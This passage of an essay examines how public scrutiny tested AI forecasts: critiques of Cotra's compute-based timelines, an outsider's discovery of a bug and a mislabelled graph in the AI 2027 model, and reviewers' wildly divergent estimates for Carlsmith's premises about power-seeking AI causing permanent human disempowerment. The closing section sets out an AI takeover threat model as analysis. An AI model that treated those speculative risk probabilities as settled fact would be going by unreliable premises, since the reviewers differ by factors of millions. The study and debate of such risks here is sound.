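The blogger nostalgebraist found and quoted the right passage, Cotra's admission. He noted that she had based the forecast on one paper about image classifiers and praised her for being open about it, but complained that "she spent time on the wrong things". This criticism was almost an aside to his main argument, which was that the model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, would continue indefinitely. He used the weak research on algorithms as another reason to distrust the dates, but did not argue that they were too late.

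Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, came closer. He guessed that algorithmic progress would be faster than Cotra had assumed, although he had two more years of data. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for algorithmic progress and the halving time of computation prices. He would have used probability distributions that could change over time.

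Kokotajlo replaced Cotra's parameters with his own and got about 2030. He wrote in 2026 that her report was one of the main reasons he had moved to that date from about 2050. Cotra had put the chance of such an early arrival below 10% in the report. This is probably the best evidence for openness in the whole case, since a reader who disagreed with her inputs used her model to reach a very different forecast.

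Other readers missed a weakness elsewhere in the model for more than five years. Cotra had judged that AI algorithms were about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one. Alexander's *Open Thread 422* (2026) relays an objection from a commenter, David Schneider-Joseph, that she had based this judgement on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, most of which had little to do with machine learning in 2020. He argued that they would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, when algorithms were far worse or far better. Alexander had not heard the point before and asked whether everyone had missed it.

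Shah had come close to Schneider-Joseph's objection in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* when he asked for the same comparisons at earlier dates, to see whether the gap between nature and technology stays constant, as the method requires. The objection remains a problem even if the gap is constant, because a constant gap doesn't show how good algorithms were in a particular year. The comparisons had been public since 2020. Raising the objection only required asking what they measured, and understanding it takes no training in neuroscience.

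### Yudkowsky's rejection of the method

In a fictional dialogue published in 2021, Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach. He thought that brains and computers use computation so differently that you can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. He also mocked the idea that researchers had finally found the method that would produce AGI. In the dialogue, a character called OpenPhil finds it obvious that the way to turn computation into intelligence is to train enormous neural networks. When reminded that nobody thought so 13 years earlier, the character dismisses that period as prehistory.

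A published reply pointed out that Cotra's argument didn't depend on modern deep learning and that her report discussed other routes to transformative AI. But Yudkowsky was right that an estimate of the computation needed means less if someone may invent a very different method next year.

He also argued, in Alexander's reconstruction, that AI would arrive before 2050. Deep learning might produce it quickly. If deep learning would instead take until the 2050s, researchers would look hard for a better method and probably find one before then. Alexander thinks this reasoning was basically right, although no such method had appeared by February 2026 and computation had remained a fairly good predictor of progress.

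A critic of the retrospective disputed that last part. Since 2024, developers have made models more capable by letting them do more computation before they answer (test-time compute). The critic estimated that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. If so, much of the recent progress came from something Cotra's model didn't include, as Yudkowsky had warned. Alexander had already described the change as real but too small to notice on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. Another commenter added that test-time compute had provided about two years of progress at almost no cost, but that it soon becomes more expensive than hiring people.

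Comparing dates can't settle this, because faster algorithmic progress and a modest change of method would both make AI arrive earlier than Cotra predicted. The answer depends partly on whether test-time compute counts as an algorithmic improvement.

### Did the structure hold?

Alexander concludes that the structure of Cotra's model was sound and one input was wrong. Computation did drive progress, companies did build the giant data centres, and correcting two growth rates in the six-year-old model gives a forecast that would have looked prescient. He therefore finds the history encouraging for forecasting, even though the model's original forecast was wrong. He isn't a neutral judge, since he co-wrote *AI 2027*, whose forecasters also extrapolate trends.

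The critic who raised test-time compute didn't accept that the report's structure was sound. He compared the report to a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation that multiplies several guesses. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of four or five. That is respectable for a calculation made without gathering any data. But the cancelling doesn't help if one of the guesses is unrelated to the thing being estimated.

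The critic thought the evolution anchor was a guess of that sort, because the amount of computation in nematodes has no bearing on how humans evolved. In a comparison he admitted was ridiculous, he imagined an economist who forecasts growth of 2.5%, but whose low estimate depends on the return of Christ and whose high estimate depends on aliens sharing their technology. Telling a prime minister that the two cancel out wouldn't reassure him, and he would start to worry about the estimates in between.

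Alexander had answered part of this in advance. Removing every anchor except the human brain with a planning horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's dates. The odd anchors therefore had little effect on the median, but this doesn't show that the remaining anchor is sound, and Schneider-Joseph's objection applies to that one. An error of a factor of ten moves the date by only a year or two, so the anchors could also be quite wrong without anyone noticing.

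### Whether another number would have moved instead

A commenter under the retrospective suggested that social pressure and the general mood, rather than one bad input, may have more or less fixed the answer in advance. In that case, even if Cotra had found the right rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable again. The commenter was accusing her only of the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not of deceit.

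As evidence, the commenter cited Cotra's decision in 2022 to move her median to 2040, the date her model had given two years earlier with its aggressive set of inputs. Cotra attributed her changes in view mostly to "thinking about things more and talking about them with people" rather than to events in the world. The commenter found it suspicious that the changes went in the same direction as everyone else's views. Cotra has since changed her view again. According to another commenter, she said in a *New York Times* discussion in early 2026 that AGI was very likely within ten years but that she expected limited effects by 2030.

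Alexander replied that looking into the case had made him believe this explanation less. He said the Hernandez and Brown study was really the only one she could use, so she had little choice of rate, and most of her other inputs were about right. Even if she had rounded their figure in the other direction, he argued, her date would still have been much too late. The table above supports him, since their unadjusted rate shortens the wait from 21.6 years to 18.0, less than halfway to 13.1.

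The commenter answered that her 2022 revision listed about five changes to the model, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. A reasonable version of the same model could therefore have given 2040 originally. This is a good reply because it shows she had room to move the date. It doesn't show that she used that room to reach an answer she already wanted. People who learn from colleagues would also tend to change their minds in the same direction as them. The commenter conceded that the suspicion was very hard to disprove.

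The finished spreadsheet can't resolve the dispute, but Cotra could have written down each input, with her reasons, before she saw the date it produced. Readers would still have had to take her word that she had done so, but they could have compared those notes with the final spreadsheet.

### The dialogue that beat the report

The critic's harshest point was that Yudkowsky's fictional dialogue, which predicted an earlier date, now looks closer to the truth than Cotra's 169-page report, which predicted 2050 with graphs and equations. Yudkowsky has explained the difference with his story of the engineer's chalk mark. The critic concluded that Cotra's forecast was bad, that Yudkowsky's was much better, and that the report had probably made the effective altruists' policies worse.

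The comparison is partly fair, because readers who trusted Yudkowsky's judgement in 2021 would have had a better idea of the timing than readers who adopted Cotra's median. But they would have had no rate to check and no way to tell how much sooner than Cotra's median he expected AGI. Kurzweil and Legg did name a period, the late 2020s, which is also earlier than Cotra's 2050, though their simpler method left out the cost of training. If AGI does arrive by the late 2020s, they will have been right partly because their errors cancelled out.

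Cotra's workings did make it possible to learn from the failure. Crox could see which input was wrong and by how much.

### What the warning was worth

Cotra warned about algorithmic progress in the text, but her spreadsheet used a single value for its rate, so her probabilities were calculated as if she knew it. Readers had to adjust the probabilities themselves to account for the warning, and most people who repeated "2050" didn't. Karnofsky, who used the report to set bounds on his own view, was more careful, but even his upper bound for 2036 was lower than he would now accept.

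Alexander thinks that if Cotra had used a distribution instead of a single value, she could have run a formal sensitivity analysis, which would have identified the rate as crucial and made an early date look more likely. As the table shows, using the whole range she reported from Grace's study, 13 to 36 months, would have given waiting times from 16.7 to 22.1 years, a wide enough spread to show that the input deserved more work. But the observed halving time of 7.6 months was well outside that range, so a distribution based on the available studies would still have given dates that were too late, unless she had widened it because she had so little evidence.

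A better response to the warning would have been to commission new measurements. One commenter wished that Cotra had had an identical twin to put more hours into that one parameter. Open Philanthropy had money, and the report went through more than a year of work and expert review. Measuring how quickly language-model algorithms were improving would have been a research project for people with machine learning experience, and Epoch later did much of it. Such a project would have used specialists where their training helped most, on a narrow question that the generalist had already identified.

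If nobody could do the work in time, Cotra could have declined to publish a median. A commenter on the critic's response to the retrospective had faced a similar choice with much lower stakes. In 2015, his employers asked him to estimate how big the market for carbon fibre in cars would be in 2025, and different reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousand times apart. He persuaded them to say so in the introduction and leave the number out, and he gave readers a flowchart of what might happen and how they could respond. Open Philanthropy was dividing up a budget and may have needed a number for its own use, but it could have kept that number private or published only the range.

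It's harder to say whether an author with better credentials would have avoided the mistake. Hernandez and Brown worked at one of the leading AI companies, and their measurement was good. The mistake came from applying it to a different task, which someone who trained language models for a living might have questioned. But the reader who knew about debt markets used that knowledge to reject one of the inputs Cotra got right.

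## AI 2027: what an outsider found in the code

Researchers needed new measurements to show how far off Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress was. The forecasters behind *AI 2027* published the code for their timelines model in April 2025, and by June a physicist with no credentials in AI had found mistakes in it, mostly by comparing the code with the forecasters' write-up.

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, told Daniel Filan (2026), in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the team hadn't seen good scenarios that tried to play events all the way through. The story comes with research supplements, and the one on timelines is supposed to show why 2027 was a plausible year.

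### How the model produces a date

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when the leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. The company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 copies for each of its human research engineers, and each copy would finish tasks 30 times as fast as the best of those engineers.

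Their simpler method extends a trend found by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The starting point is 15 minutes, the 80% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which means that the system succeeded about 80% of the time at software tasks that take people 15 minutes. The forecasters then had to make several judgements:

- They put the first doubling of the horizon at 4.5 months. METR had found a doubling time of 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months since 2024, with few data points for the recent period.
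- Lifland gave a 45% probability, and Jurkovic 40%, to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They gave most of the rest to steady doubling and 10% to doublings that get longer.
- Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years of working time. Jurkovic thought a month and a half would do.
- They expected AI to speed up AI research along the way. By the time a superhuman coder arrived, algorithms would be improving 8.5 times as fast on Lifland's estimate and 5.5 times as fast on Jurkovic's.

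The code draws values for most of these inputs from probability distributions, adds a few months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and repeats the calculation thousands of times. Lifland's median was August 2027, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The superexponential curve drew most of the criticism. Lifland and Jurkovic described it in words, and the outsider, titotal, worked out the equation. Let H₀ be the starting horizon, T₀ the length of the first doubling and α the fraction by which each doubling shortens. The first doubling takes T₀, the second T₀(1 − α), the third T₀(1 − α)², and so on. The time needed for n doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

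t = T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) ÷ α

Rearranging this gives (1 − α)ⁿ = 1 − αt/T₀. Taking logarithms gives the number of doublings by time t:

n = ln(1 − αt/T₀) ÷ ln(1 − α)

The horizon is H₀ × 2ⁿ, so:

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 ÷ ln(1 − α))

The exponent is negative, because 1 − α is less than one and its logarithm is therefore negative. As t approaches T₀/α, the bracket shrinks to zero and the horizon grows without limit. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and α at 10%, this happens after 45 months, around the end of 2028. The starting horizon doesn't affect that date. When titotal used the formula to calculate the horizon in 2030, he got a complex number.

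After three years, the bracket is 0.2 and the exponent is about −6.58. The horizon has therefore grown almost 40,000-fold, from 15 minutes to roughly 9,900 hours, or about five years of full-time work. Steady doubling every 4.5 months gives eight doublings over the same period and a horizon of 64 hours, or less than two weeks of work.

The table shows what happens if only α changes. It leaves out the effect of AI speeding up research, and the last column uses Lifland's threshold.

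| Each doubling shorter by | Horizon becomes infinite after | Horizon after three years | Time to reach ten work-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Never | 64 hours | 6.1 years |
| 5% | 7.5 years | About 250 hours | 4.2 years |
| 8% | 4.7 years | About 1,200 hours | 3.5 years |
| 10% | 3.75 years | About 9,900 hours | 3.1 years |
| 12% | 3.1 years | About 9.5 million hours | 2.7 years |
| 15% | 2.5 years | Already infinite | 2.3 years |

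Lifland and Jurkovic gave the first doubling a range of 2.5 to 9 months, but in every superexponential run they set α, the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last, to exactly 10%. They argued that growth might accelerate, because for people the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. They didn't explain why they chose 10% rather than 5% or 15%. titotal thought it was "crazy" to leave out the uncertainty on such an influential number.

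Lifland had already added it in an update dated May 2025 that he published in June. It moved his median by only one month. The effect was small, even though the parameter can change the three-year horizon by a factor of thousands, because fewer than half of the original runs used this curve and the date of crossing a threshold moves much less than the horizon does. Spreading the values around 10% also moves a median less than choosing a different central value does. Going from 10% to 5% delays the ten-year threshold by more than a year.

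### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

A Reddit user tested the simulation by starting it at a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026. Getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings. On the superexponential curve, those doublings take 44 of the 45 months, and the horizon goes from 15 minutes to infinity in the last month.

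AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the forecast, answered this in December 2025. Its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how easily the horizon doubles depends on the AI's capability rather than the date. By that rule, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years, and the model would no longer produce the odd result.

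The answer is reasonable, but it complicates one of the main arguments for publishing workings, that readers can replace an input they reject and keep the rest. Here the starting horizon, the first doubling time and α have to be changed together, and a reader who doesn't know this and edits only one of them in the code will get nonsense.

### The bug

titotal describes himself as having some familiarity with AI but as certainly no expert. He worked on the critique in his spare time, and the model had only about 300 lines of code. His most valuable check was to run it backwards. If the formula for how much AI speeds up research is right, it should also give sensible answers for the recent past. It implied that AI progress in early 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic had written in the same document that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

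In their first reply, Lifland and Kokotajlo said that they hadn't had time to look into this properly and that the size of the speed-up seemed "pretty reasonable intuitively". They later found a bug. They had meant to start from human research at a speed of 1 and let only the part contributed by AI grow exponentially. With a speed of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, research halfway there should have run at:

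1 + 0.1 × √(7.5 ÷ 0.1) = 1.87

The code applied the exponential growth to the whole speed:

1.1 × √(8.5 ÷ 1.1) = 3.06

If you project the intended formula back in time, it levels off at 1, the speed of researchers working without AI. The formula in the code falls towards zero instead, which implies that people could hardly do research before chatbots. A commenter on titotal's critique had suggested separating progress driven by people from progress driven by AI, which was roughly the right fix. Lifland and Jurkovic now say in their write-up that the bug made their median about nine months too early.

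A reader could notice that two numbers in the same document disagreed without a background in machine learning. The forecasters had used their intuition to choose many of the inputs, but it hadn't alerted them to the mistake.

### A benchmark fit that the simulation never used

Lifland gives more weight to a second method. It first estimates when AI will score 1.5 on RE-Bench, a set of tasks that METR designed to resemble the work of AI research engineers. The forecasters took that score to be about the level of the best human. The method then adds the time needed to close remaining gaps, such as handling very large codebases.

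In the write-up, the forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores, which gave a date in 2026. titotal couldn't find this calculation in the code. The simulation instead used a range of dates that each forecaster had typed in. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

titotal first accused them of leaving this input out of the write-up and called that a falsehood. He then found it in a table in the RE-Bench section, corrected his post and apologised. He still thought that most readers would assume the fitted curve fed the simulation. Lifland said that the curve had "informed" the dates and agreed to make this clearer. The corrected charge is fairer, since the information was there but the presentation gave the data a bigger role than they had.

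They also disagreed about where the curve would level off. Early data can't show this for an S-curve, so the forecasters assumed a maximum score of about 2.0. They tried values from 1.75 to 2.25 and reported that the forecast changed little. titotal pointed out that with a maximum of 1.4, AI would never reach 1.5. The forecasters replied that they had good reason to expect higher scores, because the benchmark's own reference solutions scored 1.0 and people could do substantially better. They were probably right about the maximum, but they had tested only values high enough for AI to reach 1.5. Saltelli's sensitivity auditing is meant to catch this. In December 2025, the forecasters added the words "within this range" to their claim that changing the maximum had little effect.

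The estimates for the gaps after RE-Bench rest almost entirely on judgement. For learning to work without automatic feedback, Lifland estimated 6 months, Jurkovic 3 months and a group of professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch 18 months. Lifland explained that he got his interval of 0.8 to 45 months by multiplying three rough guesses. He had asked an AI model, o3-mini, for the answer and kept it because it seemed roughly right. His admirable frankness lets readers see how little they should rely on the estimate.

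titotal mostly left the gaps alone because he thought that judging them was outside his competence. He did notice one inconsistency. To estimate the gap for complex codebases, the forecasters had assumed that horizons would be doubling every three months, but by that point in a superexponential run the doubling time would have fallen to little more than one month. A commenter objected to the whole exercise and argued that assumptions matter most in such models and that people who have worked at the leading AI companies should make them. That may be true of the gaps, but it's a poor reason to ignore a mismatch between a document and its code.

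### The graph that the model didn't produce

*AI 2027* included a graph of time horizons rising along a superexponential curve. Alexander later called a version of it "AI 2027's prediction", and Kokotajlo pointed out that a new AI model fitted the curve. titotal found that the timelines model hadn't produced the curve. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the simulations used 10%. The graph left out METR's two earliest data points, which would have made the fit look worse, and put the latest data point at 30 minutes instead of 15.

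Lifland said he had chosen 15% so that the curve would reach a superhuman coder at about the right time for the story. He had meant to replace it with a real run of the simulation but ran out of time. When he finally plotted runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, as in the story, the published curve was barely within their range. He apologised and agreed that the curve didn't represent the model. He added that on the correct graph, new AI models would have appeared slightly ahead of the prediction rather than right on it.

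One commenter called the graph deceptive and worried that the mathematics made the story seem more credible but had little to do with the authors' decisions. Kokotajlo replied that a real run would have been annoying to produce and that the 15% curve had seemed close enough, given how uncertain the forecast was. The rest of his reply partly supports the commenter's worry. He said they had set the story in 2027 because that was his own median at the time. His median moved to 2028 while they were writing, and they noted in the first footnote that their medians were somewhat later than the story.

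### Six curves through the same data

METR's chart had only 11 data points. titotal drew six curves that arguably fit them, if one accepts plausible excuses for ignoring some points, and read off when each curve would reach the two forecasters' thresholds.

| Assumption about growth | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
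| The *AI 2027* superexponential curve, with research speed-ups | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The faster doubling of 2024 and 2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth accelerates slowly, as in the whole record | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run doubling rate continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress soon levels off | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of these. He wanted to show that the forecasters had picked a narrow slice of the possibilities and hadn't justified the choice. AI Futures Project agreed that people can draw many lines through the data and liked this part of the critique enough to say that it would have suited their own blog.

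The Breznau study needed 73 teams to show how much an answer depended on the analysts' choices. One person showed this for AI 2027 in his spare time, because he had the data and could see exactly which curve the forecasters had chosen.

### The defence of judgement

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 from their bounty programme for critics. They conceded his point about the graph and also that one of their arguments for accelerating growth was flawed. They had argued that the delay between training a model and releasing it was shrinking, but titotal showed that the shrinking delay made recent progress look faster than it was. They agreed to explain that even their "exponential" curve accelerated once the simulation added research speed-ups. They also thought he might be right that the RE-Bench step was unnecessary.

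The AI 2027 team did not accept that the model was bad. They said they published it partly for reasoning transparency, because readers deserved to know where the estimates came from even if the model had serious flaws, and critics like titotal could then improve it. They also defended adjusting numbers by intuition. titotal wanted a model to have strong conceptual support or a good fit to past data before anyone based decisions on it. The team replied that nobody could get such evidence for every factor that mattered, and that leaving a factor out is also a judgement about its size.

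By December, they had concluded that accelerating growth deserved more than the 45% Lifland had given it. Their main argument is that, by METR's definition, an AI system has an infinite 80% horizon if it can complete every task that people can, however long, with at least 80% success. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if anyone ever builds such a system, its horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially. METR's researchers had made the same argument.

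titotal found the extreme end of the curve hard to believe. With the median inputs, an AI system would go from tasks worth a thousand years of work to tasks worth ten thousand in about five weeks, and he couldn't see what would change in five weeks to make that possible. AI Futures Project thought that many such objections came from treating the horizon as a measure of how difficult a task is in itself. They used it to mean only how long people take. On that definition, an AI system that plans and corrects its mistakes better than people could handle a longer task about as easily as a shorter one.

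This is a decent argument that growth will accelerate eventually. It doesn't show that growth was already accelerating at 15 minutes, when the simulation began. After more thought, Lifland's intuition was that substantial acceleration would start somewhere between tasks that take weeks and those that take months. The May 2025 update delayed the acceleration in many of the runs.

He also tried to test the 10% without letting the resulting date influence him, by estimating how hard it would be to extend the horizon at different lengths before he saw what his answers implied for the model. Comparing hours with weeks implied that each doubling should be about 7% shorter than the last, and comparing weeks with years implied about 30%. He settled on a median of 8%, partly because 30% fitted past data badly and seemed too aggressive.

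### The missing disclaimer

A commenter, who admitted to putting it uncharitably, had the impression that the authors had either tuned the technical details to match their intuitions or ignored them altogether. The commenter had never given the technical part much weight and had treated the forecast as a record of what its authors believed. The commenter was willing to give some weight to the beliefs of clever people with a good record of predictions about AI, but those beliefs are a different kind of evidence from a simple extrapolation of existing trends, which is what the presentation had suggested.

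Lifland accepted much of this criticism. He said that he had tried not to tune the parameters to his existing beliefs but had probably done so to some extent, and that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast. He also said that the modelling had changed his mind, and that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast to 2028 largely because of it. This suggests the model did influence their views, although outsiders can't tell how much.

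He agreed that readers could get the wrong impression, because the document didn't say prominently that it relied on many parameters chosen by judgement. He hesitated to add a disclaimer because he worried that people outside the rationalist community would then think the forecast was useless, when he considered it quite informative. He admitted that this might be motivated reasoning, and that he might be a hypocrite, because he had been frustrated with earlier forecasts for the same fault.

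Experiments suggest that his worry had some basis, since a vague statement of uncertainty reduced people's trust in a number much more than a range did. But one of the main things reasoning transparency requires is that authors say how much a forecast depends on intuition. Lifland had disclosed each guess in tables that few visitors would read, but had held back the sentence that summed them up for everyone else. Lifland and Jurkovic added that sentence, which says that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", in December 2025, eight months after publication.

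The commenter's response also challenges the idea that published workings let readers judge a claim directly. The commenter had relied on the forecasters' intuitions from the start, and the dispute over the workings strengthened the case for doing so. Readers who had mistaken the forecast for a simple extrapolation could learn from the dispute what kind of trust it required.

### A million visitors and a few testers

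In the first weeks, almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website and 166,000 watched one podcast interview. A video about the story later got millions of views. Only about four outsiders are publicly known to have run or closely examined the model: titotal, the Reddit user, an EA Forum writer who tried setting the probability of superexponential growth to roughly zero, and Peter Johnson, whose suggestions led to the May update. Others may have done so without writing about it.

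One person is enough to find a bug, so how few people checked matters less than whether corrections reach the people who saw the original. Almost everyone who visited the site in the spring of 2025 saw the wrong graph and a forecast with a nine-month error. The scrutiny also depended on publicity. titotal had planned to ignore *AI 2027* and wait for its predictions to fail, and he opened the code only because the story kept spreading, so the same bug might have remained in a forecast that drew less attention.

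The economist Tyler Cowen took the episode as proof that people who warn about AI need traditional peer review. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought this was absurd, writing in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, "This is the peer! This is the review!" A stranger had gone through the model in detail, and the authors had corrected his draft, then paid him and fixed their mistakes.

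One of titotal's readers replied that peer review comes before publication for good reason, since most people who will ever read *AI 2027* had read it before anyone reviewed it in this way. Hundreds of people had seen drafts, though some saw only parts. A journal referee might well have asked for the equation of the curve and a reason for the 10%. But a referee who read only the write-up couldn't have found the bug, and titotal found its effects because he had the code.

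Zvi went through the criticisms one at a time and agreed that the model had too little uncertainty in its inputs, that the speed-up formula needed work and that the gaps were mostly guesses. He worried more than titotal did that Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed enormously about the horizon needed for a superhuman coder in the first method, yet used identical ranges for the similar threshold in the second. But he thought titotal was holding a forecast about people and technology to the standards of physics, and that forecasters should have to justify only the choices that affect the result. He thought the criticisms changed the likely dates without undermining the basic picture. His own median was substantially later than 2027, though he found 2027 plausible.

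Zvi also argued that, given the uncertainty, AI might arrive sooner than forecast as well as later. Another reader pointed out that it could hardly come much earlier than 2027 but could come decades later.

### What the revisions changed

The medians below are Lifland's for a superhuman coder, using the time-horizon method.

| Version | Median |
|---|---|
| Original, April 2025 | August 2027 |
| May 2025 update, after Johnson's suggestions | February 2029 |
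| December 2025, with the speed-up bug also fixed | November 2029 |

AI Futures Project estimated that the combined effect was to lower the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. They called a change of this size normal in a young field and paid Johnson $500.

The curve at the center of the dispute about infinity accounts for little of the delay. The largest part, 13 months, came from better accounting for diminishing returns to research, as Davidson's takeoff model does. Correcting the bug added nine months. Making acceleration more likely at longer horizons, instead of setting a fixed probability at the start, added five.

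AI Futures Project released the successor, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), at the end of December 2025. It combines the timelines and takeoff models into one and lets visitors change the inputs on a website. It puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model did, largely because its authors now expect AI to help less with research before that point. They fixed the bug titotal found and also lowered their estimate of the effect itself.

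The AI 2027 team kept the superexponential curve because they couldn't find a better one that was equally simple. titotal had objected that nothing justified this curve over others that fit the data as well, and they still had no measurement that would settle the question. But they now gave a better argument for some acceleration, used a range for α instead of a fixed 10%, and admitted more clearly that they had chosen the curve by judgement.

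## What reviewers and debaters did with the reasoning they were shown

The easiest criticisms of *AI 2027* to settle concerned a bug and a mislabelled graph, because the forecasters could check that titotal was right. Most disagreements about AI can't be settled so easily. If visible reasoning lets readers judge a claim on its merits, we might expect capable people who study the same argument to move closer to agreement. Several groups have now tested this on the risk of an AI catastrophe.

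### Six premises and a total

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) splits the risk into six premises about the world by 2070, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true. The premises concern AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what power over people would let them do, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion.

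| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can afford to build such systems | 65% | 10% to over 99% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 20% to 90% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look worth deploying | 40% | 0.1% to 80% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10% to 95% |
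| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Under 1% to 95% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, which drastically cuts the value of humanity's future | 95% | 50% to 98% |

The last column leaves out one reviewer who merged several premises and an answer to the sixth that may come from a misreading.

Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of his six premises and got about 5%, an estimate he told readers to hold very lightly. Using low and high values for the premises, he got results from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also warned that most of the people he discussed AI risk with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it. He wrote that he mainly hoped to help people disagree productively rather than to push a number.

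In May 2022 he added a note that his total had risen above 10%. He didn't say which premises' probabilities he had changed, so readers had less information for checking the new number than the old one.

### What twelve reviewers made of them

Open Philanthropy asked people from various backgrounds to review a draft of Carlsmith's report. Carlsmith posted the comments of those who consented, along with his replies, in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* Ten of these reviewers signed their names and two stayed anonymous. An academic economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public.

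| Reviewer | Total | A main reason or objection |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | Over 77% | Expects society to respond incompetently, even to clear warnings |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 65% | Expects AI much sooner, and possibly no useful warnings |
| Eli Lifland | 30% | Wants more attention to how people could reach lasting safety |
| Ben Levinstein | 12% | Wants more on the balance between well-behaved and misbehaving AI systems |
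| Neel Nanda | 9% | Thinks the report neglects developers' biases |
| Christian Tarsney | 3.5% | Somewhat more hopeful about avoiding very damaging failures |
| David Wallace | 2% | Expects AI later, and thinks building it may require understanding its goals |
| Anonymous software engineer | 2% | Expects early warnings to prevent very damaging failures |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | Expects AI later, and thinks people could correct failures fairly easily |
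| Ben Garfinkel | 0.4% | Expects AI later, and thinks developers may easily select against power-seeking |
| Anonymous computer scientist | Under 0.001% | Thinks misuse by people may trigger corrections first |
| David Thorstad | 0.00002% | Wants a positive argument that AI systems would seek power |

The highest total is almost four million times the lowest. The median is just under 3%, so Carlsmith's revision moved his estimate further from the typical reviewer's.

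These numbers are only the reviewers' estimates after reading the report. Nobody published what the reviewers believed beforehand, so the report may have narrowed an even wider spread. But their estimates still differed far too much for a reader to treat their approval or criticism of the report as a judgment of the 5% estimate.

The reviewers' estimates for each premise help explain the spread in their totals. Lifland's total is about 60 times Aschenbrenner's. Lifland was four times as confident that power-seeking would grow into a permanent loss of human power, and 2.6 times as confident that anyone could build the systems by 2070. Those two judgements account for a factor of about ten, and smaller differences on the other four premises account for the rest. Readers could not have worked this out from the totals alone.

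Thorstad's case is more extreme. He thought the systems more likely to be feasible by 2070 than Carlsmith did, but gave the third premise a probability of only 0.1%. He had asked for a better argument for instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power because it helps with almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines the leading defences of the idea and concludes that none supports a version strong enough for the argument from power-seeking. Years of further argument haven't changed his mind, but anyone who wants to change it knows to start with a better argument for instrumental convergence.

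Some of the most useful exchanges took place in a comment thread after the reviews were published. Kokotajlo and Carlsmith were debating how likely it was that a trillion times more training computation would be enough for powerful AI, and how much of that probability came from cases where a million times more would be enough. Carlsmith thought Kokotajlo was making a claim he hadn't intended, so Kokotajlo drew graphs to explain his argument. After clearing this up, they agreed that language models would probably keep improving with scale for a while. They still disagreed about whether this would produce the kind of system described in the report by 2030. Kokotajlo put the probability at roughly 50%, and Carlsmith put it at roughly 20%.

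Garfinkel thought he and Carlsmith still misunderstood each other about planning. He counted a system as a planner if it could improve a decision by thinking longer, without further training. Carlsmith counted any system that ran something like simulations and based its output on them. All six premises depend on a definition that includes the word, but a long report, a detailed review and a written reply hadn't made this difference clear.

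### What the multiplication does

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky accused Carlsmith of "a blatant Multiple Stage Fallacy". He argued that a forecaster can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps, because people hesitate to give any step a very high probability and find it hard to imagine that all the earlier steps have already come true. Someone who gives each of six premises an 80% probability, for example, gets a combined probability of about 26%.

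Carlsmith had raised the problem himself. He added versions with fewer premises in an appendix, but doubted that they helped much because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also pointed out that the premises don't cover every route to catastrophe, so the product of their probabilities is a lower bound. However, he noted that a forecaster who estimates the conclusion directly may forget how many things have to happen first.

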